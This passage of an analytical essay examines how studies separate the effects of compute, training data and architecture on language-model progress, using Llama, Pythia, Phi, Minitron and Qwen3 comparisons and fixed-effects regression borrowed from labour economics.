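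Mertens and colleagues divide the variation in scores using Shapley values, as Ho and colleagues did for pairs of models. In the full sample, compute accounts for 32% and the residual for 47%, which leaves about 21% for release period and developer together. Across the full sample and three smaller versions of it, developers account for 14% to 34% and release period for 3% to 10%. When two variables rise together, Shapley values split what they jointly explain between them. This split is a convention, so the shares do not estimate what caused the improvement.

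In the frontier comparison, Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, the release period +0.7, the developer +0.3 and the residual −1.3. The compute figures for leading proprietary models like GPT-4.5 are outside estimates. If GPT-4.5's true compute were a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall by about 0.8, to 2.1, and the residual would rise by the same amount.

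### A date effect that changes with the sample

The coefficient for the last period, relative to the first, is 0.692, which gives a multiplier of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5× a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

They also fit the equation to the 122 models from the ten major developers, and then separately to the half of these with less compute and the half with more. The same conversion gives very different multipliers:

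| Sample | Models | Compute slope | Last-period coefficient (standard error) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7× |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 (0.271) | 51× |

For the major developers, the estimated shared progress is 10^(0.307/0.885), or about 2.2× (1.6× a year), but the coefficient of 0.307 does not differ significantly from zero. With the slope held fixed, the 95% interval for the 2.2× figure runs from about 0.7× to 7×. The data are compatible with no shared progress among these companies or with nearly as much as in the full sample.

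Most of the jump to 51× comes from the change in the compute slope. With the full sample's slope of 0.789, the coefficient of 0.799 would have given only 10×. Splitting the models by compute leaves a narrower range of compute in each half, which makes the slope harder to estimate. Even in the full sample, raising or lowering the slope by one standard error (0.192) with the period coefficient fixed changes the estimate from 7.5× to 5× or 14×.

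The timing is odd too. In the full sample, the coefficient is 0.702 for the middle period, slightly higher than for the last period. Taken literally, these coefficients mean the field became nearly eight times as efficient between the first and second periods and then stopped improving.

A change in who was releasing models could produce some of these patterns. The major developers supplied only 122 of the 809 models, so the date effect in the full sample mostly reflects other developers. Many of them were fine-tuning models that a larger company had already trained. When they switched to a better starting model, that company's improvement would appear in the regression as progress across the field. The release dates are also upload dates, so a 2024 fine-tune of a 2023 model belongs to the later period even though nearly all of its training happened earlier. This would make late progress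 look slower.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examines the highest scores that models reach with a given amount of compute. According to a reproduction of the analysis, these scores stayed stable over time on MMLU-Pro but rose on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. These results fit a small date effect among the best models better than a 7.5× gain across all models, although the highest scores can stay the same while the average rises.

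The 7.5× is therefore an average for this mix of models and shouldn't be read as a stable rate of progress for the field. Anyone dividing it between training data and architecture would start from an uncertain total.

### Where the training corpus enters

The calculation of omitted-variable bias for the simple regression carries over, with an extra term for the developer. Corpus quality may depend on compute (with coefficient π), on the period (u) and on the developer (w), with a remainder v for the individual model. If its effect on the log-odds is λ, the regression estimates

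$$\beta_0 + (\beta_c + \lambda\pi)\log_{10} c_i + (\delta_t + \lambda u_t) + (\nu_j + \lambda w_j) + (\varepsilon_i + \lambda v_i)$$

A public corpus that many developers adopt raises the period effect. A company's lasting advantage in filtering or generating text raises its developer effect, and the effect of a corpus that is new to one model goes into the residual. If companies with more compute also have better text, the regression attributes some of the text's benefit to compute. The same equation would hold if architecture replaced corpus quality, so each of these four terms combines the effects of data and architecture.

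Mertens and colleagues define a developer's "secret sauce" to include high-quality datasets and teacher models as well as fine-tuning strategies and good engineering, and they do not claim to separate the effects of these. They also recognise that a fixed developer effect misses innovations that a company makes partway through the sample. They had too few models to let developer effects change over time, so such innovations end up in the residual unless other companies make them too.

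The residuals are large. After allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile among the ten major developers uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. This spread is across all ten companies combined, not within any one of them. It also includes the effects of specialised fine-tuning, errors in the compute figures and noise in the scores. A much better corpus for a single release could explain some of the largest residuals, but so could any of these other factors.

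### What the developer multipliers contain

Relative to small developers, the estimated multiplier is 2.3× for DeepSeek, about 5× for Meta, 7× for Alibaba's Qwen group, 60.5× for Microsoft and about 61× for Nvidia. The gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek is 27× in the full sample and 18× among the major developers alone, so it is less sensitive to the change of sample than the date effect is. But it falls to 1.3× in the higher-compute half of the major developers' models, so Microsoft's advantage is almost entirely in small models.

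Microsoft's best-known models are its Phi models, which are small and learn largely from synthetic text. Mertens and colleagues do not mention Phi, but they take most of their data from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That leaderboard includes Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, small and medium, so Phi models probably make up most or all of Microsoft's entries.

The phi series shows how a developer can change its corpus while keeping its architecture. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5 had exactly the same architecture as phi-1. Microsoft added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic, textbook-like text to the earlier model's 7 billion, and only 6 billion tokens of the combined corpus, all filtered code, were not synthetic. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) also describes pretraining that relies heavily on synthetic text. A developer effect can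 capture this strategy because Microsoft kept using it.

Microsoft also kept improving its training text from one release to the next. For Phi-4-Mini, it used a better quality filter than for Phi-3.5-Mini, added mathematics and code, included synthetic text from Phi-4, and raised the proportion of reasoning data. The 5-trillion-token corpus was both larger and better, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). A single constant for Microsoft averages over these corpora, and the differences between them go into the period effects and residuals.

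Better text is a plausible reason for Microsoft's 60.5× multiplier, but the regression can't separate its effect from other causes. The multiplier also includes the effects of Microsoft's training recipes and any resemblance between its synthetic text and the test questions. The compute figure leaves out the compute that other models used to write that text.

Uncounted compute matters even more for Nvidia. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia did not train Minitron from scratch. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia removed the least important parts of a model with 15.6 billion parameters and retrained what was left to imitate the original.

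Retraining Minitron 4B, which has 4.2 billion parameters, on 94 billion tokens took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 10^21.4, so the figure in the regression covers only the retraining. The original model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, over 300 times as much. Including that compute brings Minitron's total to about six times that of Flan-UL2, rather than a fiftieth. Counting all of it toward one small model would overstate its compute, since Nvidia also used the original for other purposes, but leaving it out makes the small model look much more efficient than it was.

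Muralidharan and colleagues also measured how much a pruned model benefits from the original model's training. After retraining on only 1.8 billion tokens, their pruned 8-billion-parameter models had validation losses between 2.05 and 2.16, compared with 3.95 for a model of similar size that started from random weights. Much of Nvidia's apparent efficiency may therefore come from earlier training compute rather than from a better corpus or architecture.

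DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3×, by contrast, is probably too low, because the regression uses too high a compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its network for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion parameters. Mertens and colleagues put its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the usual formula gives for its 14.8 trillion training tokens with all 671 billion parameters. With the 37 billion in use, the formula gives 10^24.5 FLOP, one eighteenth as much. The regression therefore counts the compute that the architecture saved as compute used.

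### Many versions of the same base models

Mertens and colleagues found the training-set size for 211 base models, which are models that have not been fine-tuned. These appear in 770 leaderboard entries, nearly four each on average. They assign each fine-tuned model the token count of its base model, so all the versions of one base have about the same compute. Any difference in their scores goes into the developer effect, the period effect or the residual.

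The sample contains far fewer than 809 independent observations of corpora and architectures. If 20 developers fine-tune the same Llama model, they add 20 models to the sample but no new pretraining corpus or architecture. The standard errors account for similarities among models from the same developer, but not among models from different developers that share a base model, so they may be too small.

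An analyst could add a constant for each base model, so that the regression compares only versions of the same base. This is a good way to study fine-tuning, but it could no longer estimate the benefit of compute, which hardly varies among those versions. The constant would combine the effects of everything the versions share, including the architecture, the pretraining corpus and the training recipe, so comparing the versions could not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the corpus.

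### The robustness checks

Mertens and colleagues tried several other versions of their regression:

- They replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth trend by month. The developer effects and the variance shares barely changed.
- They changed the shape of the curve that relates compute to scores, again with very similar results.
- They added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the major developers, which made little difference.
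- They included ten reasoning models that the main sample omits. The variance shares stayed the same, but frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute.
- They repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5 with 785 models. The shared gain rose from 7.5× to 11×, and the spread of the residuals from 41× to 186×.

They also let the compute slope differ between periods. The slope was 0.642 in the first period and 0.160 higher in the last. This increase has a standard error of 0.193, so it is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.54, which doesn't rule out a slope that nearly doubled.

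The checks make it unlikely that the developer effects depend on how the regression handles time. They don't show what the effects consist of, because none of them adds information about a model's corpus or architecture. As the authors note, the difference between the two tests suggests that some developers aimed specifically at mathematics. Those developers could have done so through their choice of training text or through fine-tuning.

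### Release date and compute among 58 models

The overlap between release date and compute also complicates an August 2026 factor analysis of newer models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) took scores on twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard and looked for a few underlying factors that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. Among the 96 model configurations with complete scores, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in this factor.

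Zhu then removed the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. For 58 models with known training compute, removing the effect of date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing the effects of both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu says this is probably because later models are also larger, so the two variables "split their shared variance".

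Release date and compute plausibly overlap, but the overlap alone can't explain the smaller drop. The adjustment subtracts everything that date and compute jointly predict, and this total is the same however the regression divides it between them. If the two were perfectly collinear, adding compute would have left the drop at 16.5 points. The main factor's share is a ratio, so the drop could have shrunk because compute mostly removed variance from the smaller factors. With only 58 models, it could also have shrunk by chance. The correlation between release date and the logarithm of compute would measure the overlap more directly.

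## Comparisons within and between the Llama and Pythia families

The regressions so far estimate the benefit of compute from models that also differ in age, corpus and architecture. Comparing models within one family isolates this benefit better, because the developer trains several sizes of one network on one corpus with one recipe. The larger models then do better mainly because they were trained with more compute.

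For model i in family f, let

$$S_i = b_f + k \log C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where S is a capability score, C is training compute, and b is a constant for the family. When an analyst compares two sizes within a family, b cancels and the difference in scores reveals k, the benefit of compute. When the analyst compares two families at the same compute, the difference in scores is the gap between their constants, which converts to a compute multiplier as before.

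Each family's constant is a fixed effect that absorbs the architecture, corpus and training recipe together, because these don't vary within a family and usually all vary between families. Family comparisons therefore help separate the effect of compute from the effects of these other factors, but they don't separate those effects from one another.

### The slope from three Llama families

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses families in this way. It first puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

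They then estimated k within each of three families from Meta: Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168 before rounding. With k fixed at the average, they calculated b for every model with known compute and measured how fast it rose among the most capable models. The rise was 0.297 units a year, so the yearly multiplier is

$$m = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

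The table compares this with the results for other slopes. The slope in the last row follows from the other two figures in that row and does not appear in the paper.

| Source of the slope | Slope k | Yearly rise at fixed compute | Multiplier per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |
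| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× |
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× (7 to 40) |

The slope matters so much because it enters the calculation twice. If capability at the frontier rises by ΔS a year and the logarithm of frontier compute by g, the rise at fixed compute is ΔS − kg. Dividing by k gives

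$$\log m = \frac{\Delta S}{k} - g$$

With ΔS at 0.55 and k at 0.168, the central estimate of 6× implies that frontier compute grew about 4.5× a year. Keeping ΔS and compute growth fixed and changing only the slope, k, gives 3.5× a year for Llama 2's slope and 22× for Llama 3.1's, close to the published 4× and 20×. Nearly all the difference between the two families' estimates therefore comes from k.

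The published intervals understate the uncertainty. They include the error in estimating the yearly rise in b but treat each family's slope as exact, although it comes from about four models. The range across the three families, from 1× to 50×, is a better guide.

The last two rows show estimates made without grouping models by family. Fitting one line through all models while ignoring release date causes omitted-variable bias, which raises the slope and lowers the estimate of progress. Adding release date moves the estimate to 20× a year, but the authors trust this figure less because compute and methods improved together. Whitfill's selection problem could also have lowered this slope.

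The same data therefore give estimates of about 3×, 6× or 20× a year, depending on how the analyst separates compute from time. Using families is the most defensible of the three methods, but its 6× estimate still includes gains from better training text. The paper defines a shared training recipe as the same algorithms and the same training data, so b, which it calls "algorithmic quality", rises when either improves.

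The main analysis excludes distilled models. Including them adds a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15, and lowers the estimate slightly, to about 5×. According to the paper, many recent models also learned from synthetic text, in amounts that developers seldom disclose, so it isn't possible to exclude every model trained with help from another model.

### How constant the Llama families were

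The method assumes that only compute changed within each family. Meta's papers show that this was roughly true, with exceptions in all three.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two smaller Llama 1 models were trained on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The mixture of sources was the same, but the longer runs repeated more of it, going through the Wikipedia text, for example, about 2.5 times. The larger models also used half the learning rate.

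Meta trained all four Llama 2 models on 2.0 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Their architecture varied a little. Unlike the 7B and 13B models (B stands for billion parameters), the 34B and 70B models use grouped-query attention, in which parts of the network share stored information. Meta made this change so that the models would run faster, so it probably had little effect on the slope.

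Llama 3.1 is the most doubtful case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens and three model sizes (8B, 70B and 405B). The *Rosetta Stone* analysis counts four models in each family, so its fourth Llama 3.1 model can't be another size. More importantly, Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. If the benchmark scores come from the post-trained versions, this would have narrowed the gap between small and large models and made compute look less useful than it was.

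That could explain Llama 3.1's low slope, which puzzled the researchers who built the capability scale. They knew of no distillation in the smaller models and were suspicious of the estimate, but had no strong reason to drop it. The help would have had to be large, though. The 405B model used about 50 times as much compute as the 8B model. To lower the slope from 0.19, the average for the other two families, to 0.12, the help would have had to narrow the gap between the two models by about 0.28 units, or half a year of frontier progress.

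The corpus may also have changed the slope. In one experiment, Meta added the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last stage of pretraining. The 8B model's results improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405B model's hardly changed. Meta kept these questions out of the final corpus, but the experiment shows that the same text can help a small model much more than a large one. A better corpus can therefore lower k as well as raise b, but the *Rosetta Stone* method assumes that only b changes.

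Even a perfectly controlled family can give a misleading k. If every size trains on the same number of tokens, compute varies only with the number of parameters, so k measures the benefit of extra parameters. Frontier developers increased both parameters and tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, the same percentage increase in either is equally useful only when the two are in the best balance for the compute. Llama's smaller models train on far more text than that balance requires, about 290 tokens per parameter for Llama 2 7B compared with 29 for Llama 2 70B. For such models, extra parameters help more than extra text, so the slope k is too high for the frontier and the estimate of progress is too low.

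### A separate constant for every family

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the same idea to 77 models from 21 families to predict benchmark scores. A single underlying factor captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within families that had a consistent recipe, this factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained over 90% of its variation. The paper fitted a separate slope as well as a separate constant for each family.

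If two families have different slopes, no single compute multiplier holds between them. Ruan and colleagues express a model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. With the *Rosetta Stone* slopes of 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, the multiplier between the two families would fall by 60% for every tenfold increase in compute. A 10× advantage at 10²⁴ FLOP would shrink to 4× at 10²⁵ FLOP.

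*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) assumes, more strictly, that all families share the same slopes and differ only in their constants. One small model is then enough to estimate a new family's constants and predict how a larger version would perform. Each family has a separate constant for each of several skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. The method also treats parameters and tokens separately, which avoids some of the trouble with k described above.

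Maia Polo and colleagues state that the constant absorbs hidden factors such as data quality and post-training. This doesn't hurt predictions within a family, because a larger version will usually have the same corpus and architecture. But to explain the constants, an analyst would have to regress them on features of each family's corpus and architecture. With 30 families in their data, that regression would have at most 30 independent observations, and new corpora would still tend to come with new architectures and recipes.

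### Pythia and the deduplicated Pile

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia to study how models change with size and during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, in the same order, from the Pile, a public collection of English text. It also released 154 saved versions of each model from different points in training.

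EleutherAI cared more about consistency than performance when it trained the Pythia models. In a preliminary version of the suite, three models were trained with larger batches of text than the rest, and the two largest with a different learning-rate schedule. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to remove these differences. The learning rate still varied with size, as it did in Llama, because larger networks usually need a lower rate.

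EleutherAI also trained a second copy of all eight models on a deduplicated version of the Pile, from which it had removed documents that were nearly identical to others. The architecture and recipe stayed the same. This is one of the missing combinations in the two-by-two example, an old architecture on a new corpus, and developers rarely release one. (Researchers have also trained other architectures on the Pile, which gives the opposite contrast.)

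Deduplication shrank the corpus from roughly 300 billion tokens to 207 billion. The models in the second set went through their text about one and a half times to keep training compute equal. The final comparison therefore combines the effects of removing duplicates and repeating the remaining text. Biderman and colleagues also published scores from shortly before the repetition began, after about 195 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy on LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage.

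| Parameters | Original Pile, 195B tokens | Deduplicated, 195B tokens | Original Pile, 300B tokens | Deduplicated, 300B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 21.4% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| 160M | 36.8% | 39.8% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| 410M | 50.0% | 52.9% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 1.0B | 54.9% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| 1.4B | 59.2% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| 2.8B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| 6.9B | 65.7% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
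| 12B | 68.4% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 71.0% |

Biderman and colleagues conclude that deduplication had "no clear benefit", which is a fair summary of the full set of benchmarks. On PIQA, WinoGrande and the easier questions from ARC, three tests of common sense and school science, the average difference at the end of training was between −0.7 and +0.6 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point.

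LAMBADA looks like a small exception. The deduplicated models finished ahead at all eight sizes, by 0.9 points on average, though their lead was 1.6 points before the repetition began. Among the four largest models, the final lead was 0.7 points. Doubling compute raised scores by about 2.9 points in this range, so deduplication helped on this test only about as much as using 1.2× the compute.

Both sets of Pythia models use the same architecture, so a change of architecture can't be masking a corpus effect larger than the small one observed. But deduplication is a mild change to a corpus that EleutherAI had already curated. The Pile repeats some of its better sources on purpose, and Biderman and colleagues suggest that these duplicates may do less harm than duplicates in ordinary web text. They also mention that other studies did find a benefit from deduplication. Replacing raw web pages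 with filtered or synthetic text is a much larger change, and the Pythia comparison can't be used to estimate its effect.

The comparison also lacks a direct measure of how much scores would vary by chance, because EleutherAI trained each model only once. EleutherAI estimated that 25 runs of every model would cost about $10 million. In addition, the saved versions of the 2.8B models may not match the documented order of the data, so *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which uses Pythia to study how models memorise text, leaves them out.

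When Biderman and colleagues compare Pythia with another family, the effects of data and architecture are again hard to separate. Pythia processes two parts of each layer in parallel. Earlier researchers had found that this reduces performance in models below about 6 billion parameters, but Pythia did about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size, which had also trained on about 300 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues treat this as evidence against the earlier finding. But OPT was trained on a different corpus, which Meta has not released, so Pythia's text could have been better and made up for a worse architecture.

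### From Llama 1 to Llama 3

Meta changed the architecture very little between Llama generations, so the gap between two generations should mostly reflect the training corpus and recipe.

For Llama 2, Meta cleaned its data more thoroughly, changed the mixture of sources and used up to twice as many tokens. It also doubled the context length, the amount of text the model can consider at once. The new models did much better than the old ones at the same size. On MMLU, for example, the 7B model went from 35.1% to 45.3%. But it had also used twice as much compute. Comparing models with similar compute gives a different picture:

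| Model and training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 13B, 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9 | 37.0 | 10.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3 | 32.6 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama 1 65B, 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.4 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 34B, 2.0 trillion | 4.1 × 10²³ | 62.6 | 44.1 | 24.2 | 27.8 |

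At similar compute, Llama 2 was no better overall than Llama 1. This comparison may hide some improvement, because Meta spent Llama 2's compute less efficiently, on smaller networks and more text. Llama 2 34B also used about a quarter less compute than Llama 1 65B. Still, most of the visible gain between models of the same size came from longer training. An analyst who compared them by parameter count would have mistaken extra compute for better methods.

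The step to Llama 3 was much larger. The 405B model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 times as much as Llama 2 70B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says the architecture did not differ much from earlier versions and that the gains were "primarily driven by improvements in data quality and diversity", along with greater scale. Meta made four changes to the model's design:

- All sizes now use grouped-query attention.
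- The model no longer connects words from separate documents that happen to share a training sequence. This made little difference in ordinary pretraining.
- The vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, so an average token covers 3.94 characters of English instead of 3.17.
- A change to how the model represents the position of words helps it handle longer texts.

The larger vocabulary alone lets a model process about 24% more English text with the same number of tokens, and so with roughly the same compute. This gain comes from neither the architecture nor the corpus as usually defined, but the residual would include it whether that residual is labeled architecture or data.

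Llama 3 8B can also be compared with Llama 2 70B at similar compute. If Llama 3 8B was trained on the whole corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B. It is about a ninth of the size but had nearly the same MMLU score, 69.4% against 68.9%. It scored much higher on GSM8K (84.5% against 56.8%) and on HumanEval, a test of programming (72.6% against 29.9%).

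The pattern fits Meta's explanation, since the largest gains came in the subjects to which Meta had given more text. Mathematics and reasoning made up about 25% of the Llama 3 corpus and code about 17%, whereas code from GitHub made up 4.5% of Llama 1's. However, the Llama 3 scores are from a fine-tuned model and the Llama 2 scores are from a base model. Fine-tuning can greatly improve mathematics and code, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining text and how much from post-training.

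Meta's account deserves some weight because its team tested different filters and mixtures on small models before choosing a corpus. But Meta attributes the gains to data and scale jointly and doesn't say how much each contributed. The improvement in data also depended on Llama 2, which Meta used to rate the quality of web pages. It then trained Llama 3's filters on those ratings. The compute behind the ratings isn't included in the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

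### Qwen3 and the case for data

Some practitioners argue that most of what analysts have called algorithmic progress in recent years is data progress. One of their main examples is Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family, whose standard models have nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but perform far better. They argue that a developer who had only more text of the kind used for Llama 2 would need vastly more compute to match Qwen3. Alibaba instead used large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, which teach the skills that benchmarks measure.

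The argument also relies on a comparison with a model that OpenAI never released, one with GPT-4's compute and a scaled-up version of GPT-3's corpus. Such a model would probably have been much worse than GPT-4. Proponents of the argument accept that some algorithmic advances have been important, above all reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They also admit that their evidence comes mostly from experience, and propose training old and new architectures on old and new corpora to settle the question.

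Much more than the corpus changed between Llama 2 and Qwen3, which weakens the example. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Llama 2. Training the 8B model therefore took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as Llama 2 7B and twice as much as Llama 2 70B. Alibaba also used a different post-training recipe and trained its smaller models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation). The architectures are similar, so they are unlikely to explain the gap, but the example doesn't show how much of it comes from the text, the compute, the post-training recipe or distillation.

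Data could matter much more for benchmark scores than Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown of the 22,000× gain suggests. The individual innovations they identified together account for 6,930×, which leaves a factor of only about 3.2 for data selection, better tokenizers and anything else they did not count. This seems to contradict the data explanation, but both figures describe loss on general text, and synthetic mathematics problems may improve scores on a mathematics benchmark far more than they reduce that loss.

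*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses three estimates of efficiency gains with halving times between 6 and 8 months. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three older model families on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage. The three families, which include DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023, each used a fixed recipe across several sizes. The reply finds a compute multiplier of more than 10× without distillation or synthetic text. It also attributes a gain of about 2× to Muon, a newer optimizer.

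The 10× figure, if right, is good evidence that distillation and synthetic text can't explain all progress. It is much weaker evidence against the broader claim about data, because better filtering and a better mixture of human-written text could produce the same gap.

There may be no single correct share to assign to data. Large collections of checkable problems became far more useful once developers had reinforcement learning methods that could use them, and those methods would achieve little without suitable problems. This dependence is the joint effect in the last row of the two-by-two table, so the share an analyst assigns to data depends on which change comes first.

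## Dataset fixed effects and the few corpora that several models share

A constant for each model family mixes the effect of the architecture with that of the corpus, because developers usually train a new network on new text. But researchers have sometimes trained several networks on the same public corpus, or one network on several corpora. With enough overlap, an analyst can give every architecture and every corpus its own constant and estimate the two effects separately.

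For model i, let y be the logarithm of its compute multiplier relative to some reference model. The regression is

$$y_i = a_{g(i)} + d_{h(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

where a is the constant for the model's architecture g(i), d is the constant for its corpus h(i), and ε is everything else, including the training recipe. Calculating y requires a compute slope, which families with several sizes can supply.

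Labour economists use the same equation to study pay. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, followed more than a million French workers at over 500,000 employers. They divided each worker's pay into parts for the worker, the firm and observable characteristics, plus a remainder. *A Users’ Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) calls this the workhorse method of the field. It depends on workers who change firms. The worker stays the same, so the change in pay reveals the difference between the two firms. Similarly, training one architecture on two corpora reveals the difference between the corpora.

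### Connected architectures and corpora

The models form a graph in which each architecture and each corpus is a point, and each model is a link between its architecture and its corpus. An analyst can compare two architectures, or two corpora, only if a chain of links connects them.

Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002) proved the general rule in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*. Let m now stand for the number of architectures, k for the number of corpora and c for the number of connected parts. The equation has m + k constants, but the data identify only m + k − c combinations of them. Each part lowers the count by one because, as in the two-by-two example, the data fix only the sums of its architecture and corpus constants.

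Here is an example with five models and invented multipliers:

| Model | Architecture | Corpus | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | P | 1× |
| 2 | B | P | 3× |
| 3 | B | Q | 6× |
| 4 | C | Q | 12× |
| 5 | D | R | 40× |

The first four models form a chain, A – P – B – Q – C, and the fifth forms a separate part, D – R. With four architectures, three corpora and two parts, the data identify 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 combinations.

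Four of these belong to the chain, namely its overall level and three ratios. Models 1 and 2 share a corpus, and comparing them shows that architecture B is worth 3 times as much as A. Models 2 and 3 share an architecture, and comparing them shows that corpus Q is worth twice as much as P. Models 3 and 4 share a corpus, and comparing them shows that architecture C is worth twice as much as B. Multiplying the two architecture ratios makes C worth 6 times as much as A, although nobody trained the two on the same text.

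The fifth combination is model 5's 40×, which the regression can't divide between architecture D and corpus R. D could be 40 times as good as A and R no better than P, or the reverse. Training larger versions of D on R would not help, but training a single model with architecture D on corpus P would settle it. If that model reached 10×, D would be 10 times as good as A, and R 4 times as good as P.

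As in the two-by-two example, software may still split the 40× by some convention. In the French data, Abowd and colleagues set the average worker effect to zero within each connected part. Comparing two firms in different parts would then mostly reflect this convention.

The French sample had 141,552 parts, but one of them contained 84% of the workers and 64% of the firms. The others averaged one or two workers each. Researchers usually keep the largest part and drop the rest. This does little harm in labour economics, but for language models it could mean dropping most of the important releases.

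### Weak connections

Even within one part, a comparison through a long chain is imprecise. Suppose differences in recipe and chance typically shift a model's multiplier by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation on the log scale). The comparison of C with A combines the errors of four models, so the 95% interval around the 6× runs from 1.2× to 29×. If researchers also trained A on Q and C on P, and the estimate stayed at 6×, the interval would shrink to between 2.7× and 13×. Estimating five quantities from five models also leaves no data for measuring the error, so an analyst would have to get the factor of 1.5 from another source.

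*Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) shows how precision depends on the shape of the graph. Its main measure is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are linked. This eigenvalue is close to zero if removing a few links would split the graph in two. It is 0.29 for the chain above, and adding the two missing models would raise it to 1.

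The theory has been applied to elementary schools in North Carolina, where researchers use the same regression to separate the effects of teachers and students on test scores. The graph was very weakly connected. The usual standard errors for the teacher effects were on average about 40% too small, and the teacher effects seemed to vary much more than they really did.

An analyst who used weakly connected models to estimate how much of the variation in performance comes from corpora would risk overestimating it, because errors in the estimated constants add to their apparent variance. These errors also tend to make good architectures seem to go with bad corpora, since overestimating an architecture's constant forces an underestimate of the corpus's constant. Economists have found spurious negative correlations of this kind between worker and firm effects in many data sets.

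### Models trained on the Pile

The Pile, the public corpus on which EleutherAI trained Pythia, links the most model series. At least eight series used it, including three that are not transformers. RWKV is a recurrent network, while Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

| Models | Released | Architecture | Training tokens |
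|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | Transformer | 300 to 420 billion |
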